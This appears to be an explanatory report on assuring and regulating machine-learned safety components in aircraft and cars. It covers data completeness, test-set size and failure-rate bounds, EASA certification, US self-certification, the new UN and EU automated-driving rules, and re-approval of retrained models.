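- **Speech recognition for air traffic control.** The target was a word error rate of 10%, whatever the speaker's accent, speed or background noise.
- **Visual inspection of aircraft.** The target was 95% accuracy in finding damage such as dents and lightning strikes.
- **Collision avoidance for drones.** The aim was a neural network that fully reproduced the lookup tables of an existing system, ACAS Xu.

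The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect the assessment of completeness and representativeness, and drew on over 80 references. It tested the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones for similar tasks, and finally on the aviation use cases. The methods gave some useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about the numerical representations of speech. None could isolate even a subset of the factors, so a developer could not tell from a poor result exactly what to fix. The consortium concluded that no single method was enough and that all needed rigorous expert analysis. It recommended using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model's behaviour to find what the data still lacks.

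The consortium calculated precise bounds on the gap between performance in development and on new data for moderately sized networks, but its bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. Two attempts to correct for unbalanced data in the ACAS Xu case did not clearly improve generalisation.

The consortium also questioned how meaningful a figure such as 95% accuracy is when the distribution of the errors is unknown. An inspection system with that accuracy could miss a few cases of every kind of damage, or it could miss every lightning strike. MLEAP gave developers a tested set of tools but no general threshold for when a dataset is complete enough, so experts still have to decide.

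### How much test data is enough?

Because bounds based on a model's complexity are so weak for large networks, EASA falls back on large test sets. A simple calculation shows how large. Suppose that a model handles *n* independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

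(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 cases. One of the example requirements from Abbaspour and colleagues is a test set of at least 2,200 frames. Even if all 2,200 were independent and the model made no mistakes, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 730.

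Like the repeated misses of a pedestrian in a dark coat, successes on consecutive frames are not independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but these might all show one aircraft approaching one runway in the same light. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of samples as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of frames in each clip and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a clip. Take 1,000 ten-second clips, each with 300 frames, and a correlation of 0.9. The 300,000 frames are then worth only about 1,100 independent ones. Instead of 1 in 100,000, a clean result would support roughly 1 in 370. It is usually safer to count whole landings or encounters with pedestrians, and even these can be related if they come from the same airport or street.

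The bound also applies only to the distribution the developer sampled. Suppose 2% of real encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, but the test set contains none. The detector could pass 3,000 tests and still miss every pedestrian in low sun. Its true miss rate would be at least 2%, or 20 times the claimed limit of 1 in 1,000. A representative test set would contain about 60 low-sun encounters, which would probably reveal a failure that bad. But 60 encounters without a miss would only show that the miss rate in low sun is below about 5%. Showing 1 in 1,000 for low sun alone would take about 3,000 encounters in that condition.

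Completeness and representativeness conflict because testing a rare condition properly requires far more examples than a representative sample would contain. Developers can test each condition separately and weight the results by how often the condition occurs in service, but they need reliable figures for those frequencies.

Finally, a failure rate per sample must be converted before it can be compared with a failure rate per hour. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues give example requirements for a system that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. At least 99% of its classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the system makes five classifications per second, the rate at which it produces a related confidence score, it makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 errors in that time, so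 the hourly limit is far stricter.

Aircraft pose the same problem. A training aircraft might make six approaches in an hour, while a touring aircraft makes one every two hours. If the failure rate per approach is the same, the runway detector would fail 12 times as often per hour in the training aircraft. Developers can avoid the conversion by testing directly in hours or kilometres, where the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the total without a failure. The same Qualcomm paper gives an example target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. Demonstrating that by driving alone would take about three million kilometres without an event, in conditions that match customers' driving.

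## Who judges the evidence, and what happens when the model changes?

Before an aircraft design enters service, a public authority decides whether the developer's evidence is enough. For cars, who decides depends on the country. European authorities approve each new type of vehicle before sale, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### Approval before flight

A company that wants to put a runway detector in an aircraft applies to EASA for a type certificate or for approval of a change to an existing design. EASA and the company first settle which rules the design must meet. They then agree on the means of compliance, which are the tests and analyses the company will use to show that the design meets those rules.

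EASA can make objectives from a concept paper binding on one applicant by putting a special condition in a certification review item (CRI). A CRI is a document for a single project that records the issue, the applicant's position and EASA's position.

EASA concentrates on the parts of a design that are new, complex or critical, and relies on the company's approved design organisation to check much of the rest. A learned component would probably get close attention because it is new. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, a US congressional investigation criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for delegating too much of its checking to Boeing. EASA now encourages other authorities to work out early what expertise, documents and audit access they would need to oversee AI.

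### Self-certification in the United States

A US carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and needs no federal approval before selling them. Those standards do not govern how a company trains a pedestrian detector. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles after they go on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the standards assume a human driver, and that NHTSA has already investigated and recalled vehicles with automated technology.

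Waymo's driverless taxis operate under this system, although states such as California also require permits. Smart Cities Dive reported that Representative Lori Trahan brought up a recent San Francisco blackout at a congressional hearing. The blackout had darkened traffic signals, and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Federal law had not required anyone outside the company to assess in advance how the cars would perform in those conditions.

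A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would change part of this. According to the text quoted in The Trucker, a manufacturer would have to develop a safety case, the kind of structured argument that ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for, before selling an automated driving system. The manufacturer would give it to the Transportation Secretary "upon request". The bill would not require the government to approve the safety case before sale, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

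In a July letter quoted by another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for standards tailored to driverless vehicles and for mandatory safety management systems, which are a company's organised procedures for finding and controlling risks. NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance that month, and may include chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment. It is taking comments until July 2027.

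### Type approval in Europe and the new UN rules

Under type approval, a national authority checks a representative vehicle and the maker's documents, usually with help from a laboratory, called a technical service, that tests and audits on its behalf. The maker can then build and sell that type. An automatic emergency braking system, for example, must pass track tests with a dummy pedestrian under UN Regulation No. 152. Such tests can show that the system works in the chosen scenarios, but they include too few runs to show that the detector rarely misses pedestrians on real roads.

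Regulators therefore ask for more than track tests when the car drives itself. The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks, and to run a safety management system. It initially allowed only small series, limited to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year, according to the recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the amendment lifts the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The limit still applies to other uses.

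In June 2026 WP.29, a UN forum on vehicle rules, approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the two texts share technical requirements but suit different legal systems. Countries can write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law and enforce it through self-certification or national approval. Under UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise each other's type approvals.

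Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

*Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects the forum's papers, reproduces an explanation by Japan's representative that both texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. According to AUTOCRYPT, the overall benchmark is a competent human driver. Engineers still have to translate that benchmark into an error rate for each model.

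### Does anyone have to follow ISO/PAS 8800?

None of these routes appears to require ISO/PAS 8800. The EU first adopted its automated driving rules in 2022, two years before ISO published the specification, and AUTOCRYPT's account of the UN rules mentions no ISO standard.

Regulators' discussions also suggest that, by March 2025, the law had not made ISO/PAS 8800 the yardstick for auditing how companies develop AI. That month, three months after the document was published, the UK and Germany told WP.29 that approval authorities and their technical services lacked a frame of reference for such audits. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025) summarises their proposal, which led the forum to set up a working group.

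The specification is now entering regulation indirectly. The working group heard a presentation on it in June, and by August the group's draft reference document included risk management practices drawn from it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One proposed change would add the specification's nine data properties (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group plans to submit a formal version of the document in June 2027. However, the practices are illustrative, and Sweden has pointed out that regulators will still need to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

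For now, the specification probably gets most of its influence from private arrangements. A carmaker can require it in a supplier's contract, and an independent assessor can use it as a benchmark. If someone is hurt, a court might ask why the company ignored published guidance. Voluntary standards often gain influence in these ways, though it is too early to say how much ISO/PAS 8800 has.

ED-324/ARP6983 will also be voluntary, but EASA can recognise such a standard as an accepted way to meet its rules. An applicant could still propose another method but would have to persuade EASA that it was as good.

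### How EASA's guidance is becoming law

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, which is the consultation stage of its rulemaking. It proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Ryan reports that they cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to AI that helps or cooperates with people (EASA's Levels 1 and 2). Comments closed in March 2026.

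A second proposal will apply this general framework to individual aviation domains. EASA's terms of reference list the rules it may amend, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic services. Until both proposals are final, EASA has to keep settling the requirements project by project.

The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and robustness. These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which fall under the list of products in Section B of Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, leaves only a few provisions in force for these products, including the article on classifying systems as high-risk and a new one on testing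 in real-world conditions.

The AI Act's requirements reach aviation through Article 108 instead. It obliges the European Commission to take them into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. The July amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation. According to the recitals, existing aviation authorities and approval procedures stay in place. EASA has mapped the Act's requirements, such as examining data for bias, onto its own objectives.

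The Act treats cars in the same way. The European Commission's *Article 107* sets out the duty for rules on vehicle type approval, and its *Article 109* does so for the vehicle safety regulation under which the Commission makes its automated driving rules.

The duty to take the requirements into account has applied since 27 July 2026, so it did not cover the Commission's March amendment on automated driving. The high-risk obligations for AI in products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. For cars and aircraft, only the classification rule starts then, so their makers are unlikely to need a separate AI Act assessment. The changes relevant to them will come through the vehicle and aviation rules, which will have their own dates.

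The July amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so systems that only assist a user or add convenience no longer count as having a safety function. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. A runway detector that only gives the pilot information may therefore still qualify, because EASA's example project found that it could contribute to hazardous failures.

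### When the model changes

A model's weights stay fixed after release while the world around it changes. For example, cities build new kinds of crossing, and people start riding new kinds of scooter. Engineers call the growing mismatch between the model's training data and its inputs "drift". Even without drift, mistakes that testing missed can appear in service.

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers operation. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that the specification calls for continuous monitoring and ways to respond to unacceptable risks. It also requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to operation.

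Suppose customers report that a pedestrian detector misses people against a low sun. The original assurance argument wrongly assumed that the test images covered the light in which customers drive. The maker might first warn drivers or restrict the function. It would then collect low-sun images and retrain the model. Retraining can alter any of the weights and make the detector worse at something it used to do well, so engineers would need to repeat the tests for other conditions too. Finally, they would revise the argument and seek re-approval.

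The law determines whether anyone outside the company takes part in that re-approval. In the United States, the maker can release the update without outside approval, although NHTSA can still investigate or order a recall. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, the maker must run a software update management system, check whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval, and go back to the approval authority if it does.

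In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed a lighter approach for AI (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Authorities would regulate a company's processes for data, training, change control and monitoring, so model updates would not need re-approval. Approval would also depend heavily on an audit of the company's methods, since nobody outside the company would have to examine the new model.

In aviation, problems in service are handled through continuing airworthiness, the system for keeping aircraft safe after certification. The certificate holder has to investigate and report safety problems, and EASA can issue an airworthiness directive requiring operators to fix equipment or restrict its use. If the runway detector failed in low sun, EASA could ban its use in those conditions while the developer worked on a new version. The retrained model would be a change to the approved design. EASA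 approves major changes, and an approved design organisation can approve minor ones itself.

| | Aircraft under EASA | Cars under type approval | Cars in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides before service | EASA | A national authority | The manufacturer |
| Who approves a retrained model | EASA, or an approved design organisation for minor changes | The manufacturer, plus the authority if the update affects the approval | The manufacturer |
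| Main power after release | Airworthiness directives | Recall, or withdrawal of the approval | Investigation and recall |

The draft of ED-324/ARP6983 excludes models that continue to learn in service. If a detector adjusted its weights after every landing, its test results would soon be out of date. Two aircraft with the same certificate could also end up with different detectors. Developers can still collect data in service and train a new version on the ground.

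Monitoring is also difficult, because most failures cause no accident. If the detector misses a pedestrian but the driver brakes in time, the maker may never hear about it. The European Commission has therefore studied leading indicators, which record risky situations before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 would be perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. Such an indicator might warn a maker that cars are following too closely, but it would not reveal a pedestrian the detector missed.

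### Why the two industries differ

The best-documented cause is that each industry fitted AI into its existing approval system; other explanations are more speculative. EU lawmakers explicitly protected aviation's existing authorities, and US carmakers certified their own vehicles long before cars contained neural networks. The joint aviation committee also said it kept learned components out of the strictest assurance levels because of the uncertainties of a new technology.

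**Fleet size and update speed** may matter because large fleets produce evidence quickly. Suppose a fault causes one failure in ten million hours. If 500,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, a failure would occur about every 20 days. In a fleet of 200 light aircraft that each fly 150 hours a year, one would occur about every 330 years. Even if the carmaker retrained its model every six weeks, each version would accumulate 21 million hours, which without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure in seven million hours. The light aircraft would accumulate only about 3,500 hours in six weeks, which without a failure would support a claim of less than one in about 1,150 hours.

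This helps explain why carmakers rely more on field data and why aviation needs stronger evidence in advance. The argument fits airliners less well, because thousands of them each fly several thousand hours a year. It is also uncomfortable for carmakers, because the same large fleet would have about 18 failures a year, some of which could kill someone.

**Operator training** is a weaker explanation. A pilot can learn in a simulator when to distrust a runway display, but most drivers get no training on their car's detector, which ought to make car rules stricter rather than looser. EASA also warns against relying too much on the person, and says simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

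**Accident investigation** probably has more influence. Independent bodies investigate serious air accidents to find their causes, and regulators can turn the findings into new requirements. Police and insurers handle most car crashes, often to decide who was at fault. The new UN rules narrow this gap by requiring automated cars to record data about safety-related events. But Japan told regulators in October 2026 that finding the root cause could be difficult in "end-to-end" systems, where one model does everything from perception to driving decisions.

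Liability alone cannot explain much of the difference between the two industries, because injured people can sue aircraft makers as well as carmakers. It may matter more where nobody approves a product in advance, since the threat of a lawsuit then has to do more to discourage carelessness.

A European car authority decides before sale, as EASA does, so the contrast is only partly between cars and aircraft. Aviation differs from both car systems in that its authority has written detailed objectives for the learning process itself.

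### Is aviation too slow, and are carmakers too free?

Critics of aviation's route can point out that EASA published its first AI concept paper in 2021 and still has no final rules. Aviation's public examples of learned systems are mostly trials and demonstrations. Collins Aerospace's altitude recommender is a low-criticality trial, and Kairós Aeroespacial's cockpit aid, a finalist in EASA's AI competition in September, helps crews compare options. Waymo's cars already carry passengers without a driver. Delay reduces safety if a new system would prevent accidents, and EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not.

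EASA replies that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that the work required should be proportionate to the risk. A tool whose output someone fully and independently checks may need no qualification. CRIs also allow projects to go ahead before the general rules are ready. This reply is convincing for airliners, which are already very safe without learned components, but less so for small private aircraft, which have far more accidents per flight hour and whose pilots might benefit most from a runway detector.

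Brooks (2026), the executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, makes the opposite criticism of the car industry. In testimony to Congress in January, Brooks objected that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. Smart Cities Dive also quoted Brooks's complaint that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. Regulators might therefore not read a weak safety case until after a crash.

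Defenders of the bill can answer that it would add a duty that does not exist today, and that NHTSA could request any safety case and order a recall. They could also argue that approval in advance achieves little if the authority cannot judge the evidence. The UK and Germany said something close to this about type approval, and Europe's experience suggests that approval alone does not guarantee safety. But if authorities lack expertise, that seems a better reason to train them than to leave safety cases unread, especially since a company's own engineers may share any false assumption in its argument.
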